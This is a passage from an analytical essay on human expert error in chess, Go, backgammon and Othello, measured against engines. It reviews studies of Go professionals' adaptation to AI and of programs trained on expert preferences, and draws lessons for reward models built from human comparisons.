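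To check that the differences were not due to chance, Park measured them in games by two separate groups of accounts. If White scored 2 points better in one position than in others from the same opening in the first group's games, White tended to score about 1.4 points better in the second group's. The pattern also reappeared in games from June 2026. But players choose their openings, and those who choose a particular line may be unusually good at it. Park's data can't separate the effect of that skill from the difficulty of the position. A planned follow-up will assign positions to players at random.

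### Forcing play and tension

People also tend to steer games toward forcing positions, in which one move is much better than the rest. They did this even in the Freestyle tournaments of 2005–2008, where human teams could consult several engines but made the final choice themselves.

Regan and colleagues used the model of fallible choice to measure how forcing these games were. They kept the player's skill fixed and calculated how often that player would pick the engine's first choice in positions from different sets of games. This rate is higher when the best move stands out more.

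| Source of positions | Player rated 2500 | Player rated 3050 |
|---|---|---|
| Engines alone, 2007–08 | 50.0% | 59.5% |
| Freestyle finals | 54.5% | 65.0% |
| Engines alone, 2013 | 48.0% | 57.1% |

The games between the older engines lasted longer, which explains part of the gap. Excluding moves after move 60 reduces the difference between the first two rows to 3.2 points for the weaker player and 3.5 for the stronger one.

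The Freestyle teams preferred forcing play and still outperformed the engines of their time. Regan and colleagues estimated that the teams played at a rating of about 3106, compared with 2985 for the engines alone. Without the late moves, the estimates were 3112 and 3056. The 2013 engines played at about the same level as the teams but used much less forcing play. So stronger play does not by itself explain the preference, and the preference was not obviously a mistake.

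Cerioli, Lee and Servedio (2025), in *AI sustains higher strategic tension than humans in chess*, studied how long players leave threats unresolved. They represented each position as a network in which each piece is linked to the pieces it attacks or defends and the empty squares it controls. They measured tension as the largest eigenvalue of the network's adjacency matrix, the table of these links. This value is high when many pieces and squares are densely connected.

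In a comparison of 1,200 games between top human players and 1,200 games from engine tournaments, tension peaked higher in the human games, around the point where players leave memorized openings, but then fell faster as players exchanged pieces. Total tension over the first 150 single moves was higher for stronger players, in slower games, and when Stockfish searched more deeply. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) similarly describes the program AlphaZero as choosing less forced lines than people, using individual positions as examples.

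Cerioli and colleagues suggest that people simplify to keep positions within what they can calculate accurately. If so, an exchange that an engine rates as slightly inferior may be the right choice for a person. Their study doesn't test this directly, because it doesn't compare the results of players who simplified with those of players who kept the tension in similar positions.

### Giving credit for the result

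Ismail's proposed measure, Game Intelligence, combines the engine's evaluations with the result of the game. It converts each evaluation into expected points and adds up how many of these points the player's moves lost. The raw score is

Game Intelligence = result − expected points lost

A player whose errors give up 0.6 points scores 0.4 after a win and −0.6 after a loss. Ismail then rescales the scores so that ordinary online players average 100, with a standard deviation of 15.

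Bobby Fischer, Magnus Carlsen and Garry Kasparov all average 157 on this scale, although Fischer's moves lost 0.75 points per game, Kasparov's 0.71 and Carlsen's 0.66. Ismail suggests that Fischer's moves provoked more errors from his opponents.

Another possibility is that Fischer's opponents were weaker, and Ismail did not adjust the grandmasters' scores for the strength of the opposition. Working backward from the formula gives an average of about 0.72 points per game for Fischer and about 0.63 for Carlsen. Weaker opponents could account for that difference even if Fischer had no special skill at setting problems. The measure gives a player the same credit for setting a difficult trap as for facing someone who blundered unprompted.

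### Which errors practical value can explain

Practical value probably explains many small departures from the engine's choice. On the curve that Regan and colleagues fitted, two percentage points of expected score correspond to about 10 centipawns in a level position. A difference of the size Park found could therefore justify a move that the engine rates about 10 centipawns lower, but not one that loses 150 centipawns, which lowers the expected score by about 26 percentage points. Sharp middlegame positions may differ more in practical value than Park's openings do, but most departures of that size between well-matched players are probably real mistakes.

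It might also explain part of the 58–42 preference between moves that an engine rates equally. The more popular move is usually the one that looked better in a shallow search, so people may find it easier to follow up. One could test this by comparing players' results after each move. If the popular move scores no better, the preference is a bias.

Deliberate risk-taking is a weaker explanation for why errors grow with advantage, since that pattern did not change with the opponent's strength. However, *Gambits* (2021) cites an analysis of over a billion online games in which players did adjust their risk-taking to the opponent.

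In solved endgames, practical value rarely explains why a player gives up a forced win. Suppose a player who keeps the win expects to convert it 80% of the time and draw otherwise, for a practical value of 0.9. A move that allows a draw would have the same value only if the opponent then lost 80% of the time. The same reasoning applies to the endgames where stronger players blundered more often.

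Turning a draw into a loss is easier to justify, because the player may be setting a trap like move B. Calculated risks like this may partly explain why players with only one safe move blundered more often when the mistake was hard to punish.

Practical value can't explain errors in stated judgments about true value. Salant and Spenkuch's participants had no opponent to trick and no position to play afterward, and neither did composers who published unsound endgame studies.

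### Choosing the yardstick

A rater can therefore be accurate about one target and wrong about another. A coach who recommends move B against a weak opponent is right about its practical value, but would be wrong to call it a draw. Someone who prefers a chatbot's simple answer to a more precise one may be right about which would help a beginner and wrong about which is more accurate.

Researchers who grade raters should therefore use a standard that matches the question they asked. A tablebase is the right standard for judging whether a move keeps a win. How well club players score after each move, adjusted for the players' ratings, is a better standard for judging which move a club player should choose.

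Practical value is less stable than true value because it changes with the players and the time available. A rater who has learned from club games that move B works well would give bad advice to someone about to play a grandmaster. If the data contain only the rater's choice, a reward model cannot learn which opponent the rater had in mind.

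## Professional Go before and after superhuman programs

Chess engines overtook grandmasters over several decades, so players could revise their opinions gradually. Go programs surpassed professionals much more suddenly. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. By the end of 2017, professionals could run free programs of superhuman strength. They had learned the opening from a centuries-old tradition, so they would have shared any mistakes in it. If the tradition contained mistakes, professionals' moves should have improved once programs could evaluate them, and improved most in the opening, where players rely more on inherited teaching than on calculation.

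### Scoring a professional's moves

Shin, Kim and Kim (2020), in *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, analysed 1.36 million moves that Korean professionals played between January 2014 and March 2020. For each move, they had the program Leela Zero choose a move in the same position. The player's loss is the difference in winning chance between the two moves, in percentage points, similar to centipawn loss in chess studies.

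The average loss was 3.49 points per move and the median 1.68, so a minority of large mistakes accounted for much of the total. Each player made about 108 moves per game, which implies a total loss of over 300 points per player. Losses this large are possible because the two players' mistakes repeatedly offset each other.

In September 2020, a 13-year-old professional secretly used a Go program in an online tournament game, as she later admitted. Over the first 50 moves, her average loss was 1.02 points in that game and 2.35 in her 51 others. Her median loss differed much less, at 0.60 points in that game and 0.75 in the others. The program seems to have helped mainly by preventing occasional large mistakes, although one game is a small sample.

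### Who improved, and when

Shin and colleagues found that professionals' average loss barely changed in the year and a half after AlphaGo's victory. It fell clearly after Leela Zero became available in October 2017, mostly in the first 50 moves. Between moves 51 and 140, the average loss stayed about the same.

South Korea's compulsory military service provides a comparison group. Male players must serve for 18 to 24 months, and most soldiers had neither the time nor the computers to study with the new programs. Players who were serving when the programs arrived did not improve. After Leela Zero's release, the average loss over the first 50 moves fell by 0.28 points more among other players than among soldiers. Military service probably doesn't explain this difference, because players who served in 2015, before AlphaGo, did not play reliably worse than the rest.

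Shin and colleagues conclude that professionals learned little from AlphaGo's published games, which showed only its moves, and much more from tools that showed how a program evaluated each option and how it would continue. The first claim is less certain. Between AlphaGo's victory and Leela Zero's release, the estimated difference between soldiers and other players was 0.08 points, with a standard error of 0.13, which is consistent with an effect as large as the later one. The tools also let players check their own games, so the amount of feedback may have mattered as much as any insight into a program's reasoning.

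In *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023) found a similar improvement in 24,973 major games from 2015 to 2019. They scored 749,190 moves by 1,241 professionals, an average of 30 per game. Before February 2017, when the free program Leela came out, players lost an average of 2.47 points per move. Afterward they lost 0.76 points less, a reduction of about 30%. They made fewer moves that lost ten points or more, and their worst mistakes became smaller. The improvement was largest early in the game. Younger players improved more than older ones, and weaker professionals more than stronger ones.

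The two studies date the change eight months apart, since Shin and colleagues saw little improvement before October 2017. Players took up the programs gradually, so neither date marks a sudden change. *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) reports that move quality had been fairly stable before the programs arrived and levelled off again in under two years, as one would expect if the programs corrected a limited number of mistaken beliefs.

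A program's evaluations can correct a player's false beliefs but can't prevent miscalculations during a game, so the 30% reduction is a rough estimate of how much of the professionals' error was systematic. The estimate may be too high, because studying at home also removes individual slips in familiar positions, or too low, because players could share mistaken beliefs too complicated to correct even with a program's help.

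### New moves and copied moves

Professionals also began to play more moves that nobody had tried before. A later study by Shin and other colleagues, covering games from 1950 to 2021, found that moves improved as they became more novel. But a move counts as new even if the player took it from a program, so this finding doesn't show that programs led players to invent better moves themselves.

Copying was part of the change. Choi and colleagues found that players' moves increasingly matched a program's first choice, although players had no access to programs during games. Players had probably seen a program make many of the new moves. Neither the rise in novelty nor the rise in matching shows what share of the gain came from the players' own ideas. To separate copying from original ideas, one could count the new moves that programs available at the time did not recommend, and use a later,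 stronger program to check whether those moves also improved the player's position.

### The corner sequences that professionals abandoned

The clearest sign that professionals shared their mistakes comes from the corners of the board, where play usually begins. Players know hundreds of standard corner sequences, called joseki, which they regard as fair to both sides. *The dual edges of AI* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) covers 80,952 corner sequences from professional games played between 2003 and 2021, each consisting of the first eight alternating moves in one corner. After February 2017, the most popular sequences until then quickly fell out of use, and four of the five that became most popular had previously been rare.

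| | Before the programs | After |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the sequence that became most popular | About 0% | Up to 18.7% |
| Combined share of the four most popular sequences | 8–13% | Up to 37% |
| Chance that two randomly chosen sequences match | About 0.5% | About 5% |

The new sequences also gave the two players more equal winning chances than the old ones, according to the program's estimates. These estimates are not an independent check, since players adopted the new sequences because similar programs recommended them.

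The best-known reversal concerns the 3-3 point, which is on the third line from both edges of a corner. When the opponent has a stone on the nearby 4-4 point, a player can invade at 3-3 and secure the corner, but the opponent gets a wall of stones facing the rest of the board. Professionals used to teach that invading early was a mistake because the wall, which helps in later fights and in building territory, was worth more than the corner. Programs often invade early, and professionals now do too, which suggests that professionals had overrated the wall in these positions.

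It is hard to say how many points players lost because of this belief. A program's evaluation of an invasion depends on the rest of the board, and the average losses combine invasions with every other kind of move. The averages probably understate the points lost to the beliefs that changed, because they include many moves that were already good. If only one move in five was affected, for example, the average improvement of 0.76 points would mean that those moves improved by about 3.8 points each.

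### Why professionals did not notice

The level of agreement among professionals did not show that these sequences were inferior. Before 2017 two randomly chosen sequences matched only about once in 200 times, because players thought many sequences were about equally good. Pooling their choices could not have ranked the sequence that later became the most popular first, because hardly anyone was playing it. The error would therefore not have averaged out, although the variety might have looked like random error. A reward model trained on these choices would have had almost no comparisons that included the later favorite. The analysts who misjudged small Go boards made the same kind of mistake when they overlooked a strong early move.

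Professionals play too few games for the results to reveal that a sequence is slightly worse than the alternatives. Choi and colleagues' data contain about 4,300 corner sequences a year, and each of the most popular ones made up roughly 2.5% of them, or about 107 a year. Measuring a sequence's winning rate to within two percentage points takes about 2,400 games, or over twenty years at that rate. A loss of two points on a program's scale may also have a smaller effect between people, because the program's estimate assumes near-perfect play afterward, while professionals make many later mistakes that can cancel a small advantage.

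Players therefore relied partly on each other's opinions. Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, gives an example from 1996. Go Seigen, one of the strongest players of the twentieth century, criticized an eighth move that had become increasingly popular and had a respectable winning rate. The move vanished from professional play soon afterward. Go Seigen may have been right, but the professionals who came to agree on the move were not judging it independently, so asking a hundred of them about it in 1997 would mostly have measured how widely his opinion had spread.

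### What the tradition got right

The same history also shows that a profession can get a great deal right without a stronger judge. Beheim examined 118,348 games from 1600 to 2024, focusing on the first two moves. The distribution of these moves changed sharply in 2018, but the pace of change returned to its earlier level within a few years. The main families of openings are still the ones that players established during the twentieth century. Later programs, unlike the 2016 version of AlphaGo, learned without human games and arrived at similar openings.

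Beheim concludes that the programs brought incremental rather than revolutionary change. This is compatible with the large changes in corner play, because the first two moves of a game give little information about how players continue a corner fight. Professionals seem to have known where to play first but misjudged some of the corner moves that followed, though many of the old sequences may have been only slightly inferior.

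Human play had also been moving toward the programs' choices long before the programs existed. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (Brinkmann et al., 2022) describes a replay of 300 years of games in which the players' moves increasingly matched those a modern program would choose. The match rate rose steeply after 2017. Trial and error had already been correcting traditional play, but far more slowly than the programs did.

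### Understanding or memory

Players who understood why a program preferred a move should be able to use the idea in other positions, rather than losing the benefit once the game left the lines they had memorized. In the opening, professionals seem to have memorized a good deal. Choi and colleagues found that they now spend less time on standard corner sequences and more on later moves, which they can't prepare in advance. Moves after the 50th did not improve, which also suggests that players carried little over into the middlegame.

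Many players told Michelle Kim, in interviews for *MIT Technology Review*, that the first 50 moves are often identical to a program's suggestions (reproduced in Fanatical Futurist's *AI and intelligence*, 2026). Lee Sedol, who has retired, objected that "if you copy your moves from an answer key, that's no longer art".

Choi and colleagues favor understanding as the explanation, at least for the best players. In 2021 the ten most common corner sequences made up 66.8% of those started by players in the top tenth of the rankings and 52.6% of those started by players in the bottom tenth. They argue that because programs do not explain their choices, only a strong player can work out why a sequence is good and how to follow it up. But top players may also have spent more time preparing. Adoption is also a poor measure of benefit, since weaker professionals adopted the new sequences less but their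 moves improved more.

Professionals may also have become better at middlegames, if they now play more complicated ones and still lose no more per move. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, measured the tension in professional games from 1980 to 2026, adapting a method two of them had used for chess. They linked groups of stones to each other and to contested areas of the board, with stronger links where an extra stone would change who controls both. Tension was higher after 2016 than before.

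Programs can explain only part of this trend. Tension began to rise after 2008, when the best programs were still much weaker than professionals, and peaked in 2016–2019. Greater skill alone doesn't explain the rise either, because higher-ranked players have less tension in their games than lower-ranked ones. Cerioli and colleagues attribute the rise to learning from programs, but professionals have not copied some of the more obvious features of how programs play. Since 2016, professionals have played slightly closer to the previous move and more often in contact with enemy stones, while programs in computer tournaments play farther away and make less contact.

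*Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) offers some evidence that the best players work out many of their moves during the game. A network that imitates human play predicted elite chess players' moves better when it was also given the results of an engine's search. The search helped most when the move the network ranked first had a tactical refutation and the player avoided it. Carlson interprets this as a sign that players calculate rather than recall engine moves, and reports a similar pattern in Go. These tactical moves differ from opening judgments, which players can rarely verify by calculation.

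To test directly whether professionals understand a program's new idea or have only memorized a sequence, researchers could give them unfamiliar positions where the idea works and similar-looking ones where it fails. Players who had only memorized the sequence would tend to play it in both.

### Where professionals still differ from programs

Professionals still disagree with programs on most moves. Fanatical Futurist cites a 2023 study in which top players matched a program's recommendation on just over a third of their moves. Many of the other moves may be nearly as good, so how much value players' moves lose is more informative than the match rate.

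Cerioli and colleagues used KataGo to measure these losses in 200 professional games played since 2016, and counted a move as an error if it lost more than three points of territory. Professionals made such errors on 5% of their moves. In 200 games from computer tournaments, the programs appeared to make them on 21%. The programs' higher rate comes from measuring errors in points. Go programs are usually built to maximize their chance of winning, not their margin, so a program that is far ahead will give up points to play safe. Programs also play on in lost games that a person would resign, and make hopeless moves.

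Cerioli and colleagues then counted only the moves until one side's winning chance first exceeded 90%. The error rate was 4.4% for professionals and 2.1% for the programs, some of which were no stronger than amateurs. Professionals made almost no errors in the first 40 moves. Their error rate rose to 5–10% between moves 80 and 150, and approached 15% between 170 and 190. Cerioli and colleagues suggest complexity, fatigue and time pressure as possible causes.

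Shin and colleagues had found a different pattern, in which losses peaked in the middlegame and then declined, probably because they measured winning chances in all positions. Late in a game one side is often clearly ahead, and even a mistake of several points barely changes its chance of winning. The endgame is still a weakness for people in close games.

We can't tell from the error rate alone whether these late errors are random slips by tired players or shared misjudgments that study with programs has not corrected.

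### Mistakes that players and programs may share

Professionals now agree more than they used to, and by the programs' estimates they also play better. But their agreement is now weaker evidence that a move is good. If a thousand professionals prefer a corner sequence because they studied it with the same program, their choices count for little more than one judgment. A mistake in that program's opening evaluations could spread through the whole profession, and comparing professionals with each other or with the program would not reveal it.

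Comparing programs can reveal their mistakes only if those mistakes differ. Cerioli and colleagues compared KataGo's predictions of who would control each empty point with Leela Zero's in 50 positions and found they mostly agreed closely. But both programs learned by playing against themselves, and trained opponents have beaten both by exploiting the same blind spot. Their agreement on an opening is reassuring but doesn't prove they are right.

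Evaluations also depend on the rules. White receives extra points, called komi, to offset Black's advantage of moving first. With a komi of 7.5 points, KataGo gives Black about a 40% chance of winning from the empty board. Cerioli and colleagues used that komi throughout their analysis of errors, although 6.5 points is also common in professional games. The one-point difference matters little when they measure losses in points, but it can change which positions count as close. Shin and colleagues' program used Chinese rules to score games played under other rules, which made its evaluations of late moves inaccurate. They excluded moves after the 150th when they compared winners with losers.

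Komi matters even more in comparisons across many decades. It became standard only in the early 1950s, and tournaments later raised it from 4.5 points to 5.5 and then 6.5. Before komi, Black could win by playing safely and keeping the advantage of the first move, while White had to take risks to catch up. A program that assumes a modern komi would count some of those sensible decisions as mistakes, which would exaggerate how much professionals have improved since.

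## Programs trained on expert comparisons and expert moves

The most direct way to test what a program would learn from fallible experts is to fit a score to human judgments in a game, let the program choose the moves that score best, and measure how well it plays. As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published such a test with a modern reward model, trained on people's comparisons of chess or Go positions and graded by an engine. The closest studies are older and use much simpler models, but several include all three steps.

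### Turning annotators' symbols into a score

Strong players often annotate games after a tournament, using standard symbols. They rate moves from "??" (very poor) to "!!" (very good), and positions on a seven-point scale from a decisive advantage for White to a decisive advantage for Black. Annotators have no clock and can consult books, colleagues or computers, so their judgments are carefully considered.

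Wirth and Fürnkranz (2012), in *First Steps Towards Learning from Game Annotations*, used the symbols as training data. They found 86,767 annotated games in a commercial database and looked for positions in which annotators had marked two moves differently. If one move had "??" and another had "!?" (interesting), they recorded a preference for the second. This gave them about 190,000 move preferences.

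They then fitted a score to these preferences. It was a weighted sum of 16 features that the chess engine Cuckoo already calculates, such as material, king safety and rooks on open files:

score(p) = w₁f₁(p) + w₂f₂(p) + … + w₁₆f₁₆(p)

Here p is a position, each f is the value of a feature and each w is its weight. If an annotator prefers p to another position q, p should score higher, which restricts the weights. For example, if q is a pawn ahead but the king is two units safer in p, preferring p implies that two units of king safety are worth more than a pawn. Wirth and Fürnkranz used a ranking support vector machine, a standard method that looks for weights that violate these restrictions as little as possible. Like a Bradley–Terry model, it uses only the difference between two scores.

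The methods predicted between 65% and 69% of the preferences held back from training. The ranking method, whose weights were used in the engine, predicted 65%, compared with 66% for Cuckoo's original weights, which its programmer had tuned by hand.

In play, the difference was much larger. The original engine was rated 2966 in the tournaments, and the engines with learned weights were rated below about 2640. Under the Elo formula, a gap of that size means the original engine would be expected to score about 87% of the points against them. An engine with random weights was rated 2332, so learning from the annotators' preferences improved the program a lot, but far less than its programmer's knowledge had.

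A one-point difference in accuracy therefore accompanied a difference of more than 300 Elo points. Predictive accuracy counts every preference equally, but misjudging one important feature can lose an engine many games. Developers often test a reward model by checking how many held-out comparisons it predicts correctly, and here that test would have shown almost none of the difference in playing strength.

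### What annotators leave out

The engines in the first study improved as the training data grew, so a larger dataset might have closed the gap. In *Preference Learning from Annotated Game Databases* (2014), Wirth and Fürnkranz added the annotators' verdicts on positions. They compared every pair of positions with different verdicts in the same game, which produced 5.05 million position preferences. They did not compare positions from different games, because one annotator's "decisive" advantage might be another's "moderate" one.

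Engines trained on position preferences played much better than engines trained on move preferences alone. It is hard to tell whether position preferences are more informative, because even the smallest set of them was over twice as large as the full set of move preferences. But increasing the position preferences from 0.5 million to 5.05 million made little difference, and adding the move preferences didn't help. The original engine was still stronger than the engines trained on preferences.

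A shortage of data can't explain that result. Neither can the simple form of the score, because the hand-tuned weights apply to the same 16 features. Wirth and Fürnkranz examined the learned weights and found that the score undervalued material. They suggested that annotators mostly comment on interesting positions, where the evaluation isn't obvious. Few annotators point out that a player who has lost a queen for nothing is losing.

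This could distort the weights. Suppose White has given up a knight, worth about three pawns, for an attack worth two and a half. An annotator correctly calls the position slightly better for Black. If none of the 16 features measures the attack, the extra knight has to account for Black's slight advantage, so its fitted weight will be about half a pawn. Positions in which White has lost a knight for nothing would correct this mistake, but annotators skip those positions.

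To test their explanation, Wirth and Fürnkranz created lopsided positions by removing a random piece from the losing side in each position that an annotator had called decisive. They recorded each new position as even worse for that side. Engines trained with these extra comparisons beat all the other learned versions. Adding positions in which a player had resigned did not improve them further. The best learned engine was still weaker than the original, so selective annotation probably explains only part of the gap.

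The score would have undervalued material even if every verdict had been correct, because of which positions the annotators chose to judge. Searching makes the problem worse, since an engine examines huge numbers of positions in which one side has lost a piece. A reward model may have a similar weakness if its raters compare only competent answers. Training a second AI on its scores can then produce kinds of answers that no rater has compared.

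### Closer agreement, weaker play

In an earlier study, *Evaluation Function Tuning via Ordinal Correlation*, Gomboc, Marsland and Buro (2004) came close to measuring overoptimization directly. They collected 649,698 positions with annotators' verdicts from *Chess Informant*, a series that covers important tournament games, and used Kendall's tau to measure how well the engine Crafty agreed with the annotators. Tau is the share of all pairs of positions that the engine and the annotators rank in the same order, minus the share they rank in opposite orders.

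Agreement between Crafty and the annotators rose from 0.21 when the engine searched to depth 1 to 0.58 at depth 7. With ties excluded, they ordered 63% of pairs the same way at depth 1 and 84% at depth 7. Engines play better when they search deeper, so the annotators' judgments evidently contained a good deal of truth. Agreement with them therefore seemed a reasonable target for training.

Gomboc and colleagues adjusted 11 of Crafty's weights to maximize agreement with expert assessments on a sample of 32,768 positions. They tested the tuned engine after different numbers of rounds in 60-game matches against the unmodified engine. When tuning started from deliberately poor weights, the engine's score rose from 6% to 57% after 300 rounds, then fell to 49% after 600. In a larger test with 400-game matches, the best result also came after 300 rounds.

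They then started from Crafty's own hand-tuned weights. Over 150 rounds, agreement with the annotators rose from 0.42 to 0.51, but the engine's results got worse:

| Rounds of tuning | Score against unmodified Crafty |
|---|---|
| 25 | 50.8% |
| 50 | 52.5% |
| 75 | 45.0% |
| 100 | 46.7% |
| 125 | 34.2% |
| 150 | 42.5% |

Each match is too short to be reliable on its own, but when the results are pooled, the tuned engine scored 52% in the first two matches and 42% in the last four. The main weight for king safety had risen to almost four times its original value. This and the change in a related weight made the engine ignore the opponent's king and give up a great deal to protect its own. When Gomboc and colleagues kept those two weights fixed, the tuned engine was not reliably weaker than the original.

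The mix of positions may have caused the problem. The annotators had called about 155,000 positions winning for White but only about 38,000 slightly better for Black. A change in the weights could therefore raise overall agreement by ranking common types of position better, even if it ranked rare types worse. In later experiments, the team used equal numbers of positions from each category. The strange king-safety weights did not reappear, and the tuned engine usually scored between 44% and 52%. But these experiments also used much shorter searches, so the more even mix may not be the only reason.

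The developers of Deep Thought, the predecessor of the chess computer Deep Blue, had noticed something similar when they fitted its weights to the winners' moves in 868 grandmaster games. According to Gomboc and colleagues, Deep Thought's best settings came before its agreement with the grandmasters peaked. Both teams could detect this by playing matches, but a developer with only the experts' judgments would see agreement keep rising and have no reason to stop tuning.

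### Comparison training in backgammon

In the late 1980s, the IBM researcher Gerald Tesauro built a backgammon program whose design closely resembles that of a modern reward model. His earlier network had learned to score each move numerically. In *Connectionist Learning of Expert Preferences by Comparison Training*, he argued that experts don't naturally think in such scores and that comparisons would suit them better. He recorded 400 games in which he played both sides, and treated every move he chose as better than each of the roughly 20 alternatives.

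The new network took two positions and predicted which was better. Each of its two matching halves reduced one position to a single number, and the prediction depended on the difference between the two numbers. The network therefore could not rank A above B, B above C and C above A.

| | Trained on scores | Trained on comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Matched Tesauro's choice in general positions | 58% | 65% |
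| Games won against the commercial program Gammontool | 59% | 64% |
| Games won against Tesauro | 35% | 42% |

The comparison network did better on all three measures, although it had only about 300 weights for general positions instead of 8,000. It still lost to its teacher over 400 games, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

Tesauro also warned that a network must be trained on bad alternatives, since otherwise it tends to score everything highly. His method provided them automatically, because most of the moves an expert rejects are bad. They are missing when chess annotators mark only interesting positions.

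### Self-play in backgammon

Tesauro later built TD-Gammon, which learned by playing against itself instead of from experts' choices. After each move, it adjusted its earlier estimates toward the latest one, and at the end of a game, toward the actual result. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) compares it with Neurogammon, his program trained on recorded expert games, which had won the backgammon event at the 1989 Computer Olympiad.

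TD-Gammon started with no knowledge of strategy. After 200,000 games, it played about as well as Neurogammon, which had learned from experts and used features Tesauro designed by hand. When Tesauro gave TD-Gammon the same features, it became much stronger than any earlier program. A later version lost a 40-game session to the former world champion Bill Robertie by one point.

TD-Gammon also exposed mistakes that experts shared. For thirty years, nearly all of them had played opening rolls of 2-1, 4-1 and 5-1 by moving a checker to a point where the opponent could easily hit it. When TD-Gammon played out the alternatives thousands of times, a different move did better. A few top players tried it successfully in tournaments, and the old move almost disappeared. As with the corner sequences that Go professionals abandoned, a score trained on experts' earlier choices would have ranked the inferior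 move first. TD-Gammon played both sides, so its analysis is not completely independent evidence, but the tournament results also favored the new move.

The program's estimates were often wrong by a tenth of a point or more, which is larger than the difference between many good and bad moves. It still chose well because the options in a position usually look alike, so the network misjudges them all by about the same amount. Reward models can benefit from the same effect when they compare similar answers. The errors are less likely to cancel when the model compares an ordinary answer with an unusual one produced by training.

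### Where expert comparisons worked well

Expert comparisons have also helped some strong programs. Paulsen and Fürnkranz (2010) report in *A Moderately Successful Attempt to Train Chess Evaluation Functions of Different Strengths* that Tesauro used a variant of comparison training to improve Deep Blue's evaluation. They say this made a crucial difference in the 1997 match against Kasparov, but do not say how much strength it added.

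More detailed evidence comes from Othello, a game in which players capture discs by flipping them to their own color. In *Preference Learning for Move Prediction and Evaluation Function Approximation in Othello*, Runarsson and Lucas (2014) trained a scoring function on 1,000 games from the French Othello league. They treated each move played as better than every legal alternative, as Tesauro had done. The best version predicted 53% of the moves in another 1,000 games.

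Runarsson and Lucas then entered the scoring function in a tournament with 16 others, each of which looked only one move ahead. It won its match against each of them. Against the strongest, which had learned through self-play and simulated evolution, it won by 1,134.5 points to 865.5. That rival did better against weak opponents. They suggest that it had learned to exploit poor play, which is rare in games between strong players.

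Training on comparisons also made better use of the 1,000 games than training to predict the winner. With simple features, the program trained to predict the winner learned that corners are valuable but not that the squares next to them are dangerous. The program trained on comparisons learned both, probably because comparisons include the dangerous moves that experts rejected or never considered.

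The Othello score may have done so much better than the chess score partly because it could use thousands of board patterns, while the chess score had only 16 features. The self-taught programs it played against were also modest compared with the best Othello software. So the tournament shows that a program can learn efficiently from expert choices, but not that expert choices are a better source than extensive self-play. Even in this tournament, one of the strongest programs was self-taught and often disagreed with the human players.

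### What a program learns from amateurs

Paulsen and Fürnkranz tested whether a program trained on weaker players' moves would play like them. They trained four versions of a chess evaluation, each on games by players rated about 1000, 1200, 1400 or 1600. They again assumed that a player preferred the chosen move to each of the roughly 29 alternatives.

All four versions undervalued the stronger pieces, rating a rook at about 3.3 pawns instead of the usual 5 and a queen at slightly more than 5 instead of 9. Paulsen and Fürnkranz suggest that winning a queen decides fewer games between weak players, because the player who is ahead often blunders later. But they trained the program on moves, not results, so a more direct explanation may be that amateurs often leave a queen where the opponent can take it, or fail to take the opponent's. If amateurs overlook queen captures about as often as pawn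 captures, their moves will make the queen look less valuable relative to the pawn than it is.

The four versions differed much less in strength than the groups of players they were trained on. A player rated 1600 should score about 97% against one rated 1000. When the programs searched two plies ahead (one move by each side), the version trained on the 1600 group scored 63.5% against the version trained on the 1000 group. At four plies, it scored 53%.

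One reason may be that much of the difference between these players is random error, which largely averages out over thousands of moves. But the evaluation was also limited to general preferences, such as the value of a knight or an open file. It couldn't represent most of the tactical oversights that lose amateur games, so the experiment can't show how many of them were random.

All four versions lost to the program's original hand-set weights, scoring 37–44% at depth 2 and 22–38% at depth 4. On a chess server, the version trained on the weakest players reached a blitz rating of 1088 when it looked only one move ahead, and 1839 when it could search for as long as the clock allowed. The evaluation was the same in both cases, so the increase came entirely from search. Server ratings are not directly comparable with those of the players it learned from, but the result suggests that a program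 can outplay such players while keeping some of their errors in evaluation.

### AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero

The original AlphaGo learned from human games which moves to consider. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, trained a network on about 30 million positions from games between strong amateurs. It predicted the human move 57% of the time. They then improved a copy through self-play, and the copy won more than 80% of its games against the original when neither used search.

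In the complete program, however, the weaker human-trained network was better than its self-play copy at proposing moves to search. Silver and colleagues suggest that this is because people choose a wide range of promising moves, while self-play had taught the copy to concentrate on a single best one. But AlphaGo played better when its estimates of who was winning were based on games by the self-play network rather than the human-trained one.

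AlphaGo Zero learned without human games. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues compared it with a network of the same design trained to predict human moves. The human-trained network was better at predicting professionals' moves, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of starting to train. AlphaGo Zero was also better at predicting who would win professional games. After three days, it won 100–0 against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol.

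Differences in training data confound this comparison between human judgment and the truth. The human-trained network had a fixed collection of games, while AlphaGo Zero generated millions of new ones, each with a known winner. It could also practise the positions that arose from its own mistakes. The result does show that a program can become much stronger while moving away from expert choices, so less agreement with experts does not imply worse play. For most chatbot answers, no rule determines which one is better, so developers can't replace their raters with self-play in the same way.

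### When a program outplays the people it imitates

A model trained to imitate people can sometimes play better than they do, even without search or self-play. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict moves in Lichess games. Models trained only on games by players rated up to 1000 or 1300 reached a rating of about 1500. A model trained on games by players rated up to 1500 did not clearly surpass those players.

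The improvement depended on how the model turned its predictions into moves. If the model chooses each move as often as the players do, it also reproduces their mistakes. Lowering a setting called the temperature makes the model favor the most popular moves more strongly, which works like a majority vote. At a temperature of 0.5, for example, the model squares every probability and rescales the results to add up to 1.

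A model trained on players' moves can outplay the players only if their mistakes are diverse enough. If 40% of players find the best move and the other 60% divide evenly among twelve mistakes, the model plays the best move 84% of the time at a temperature of 0.5. But if 40% find the best move, 45% make the same mistake, and the rest divide evenly among three other mistakes, the model makes the shared mistake 55% of the time at that temperature.

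Zhang and colleagues attribute the result for the 1500 group to stronger players' less varied choices. This fits the evidence that some errors, such as the preference for moves that look good in a shallow search, become more consistent as players improve. But all three models reached roughly the same level, which may also have been the limit of what a model of that size could learn without searching.

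### Strong models taught by weak ones

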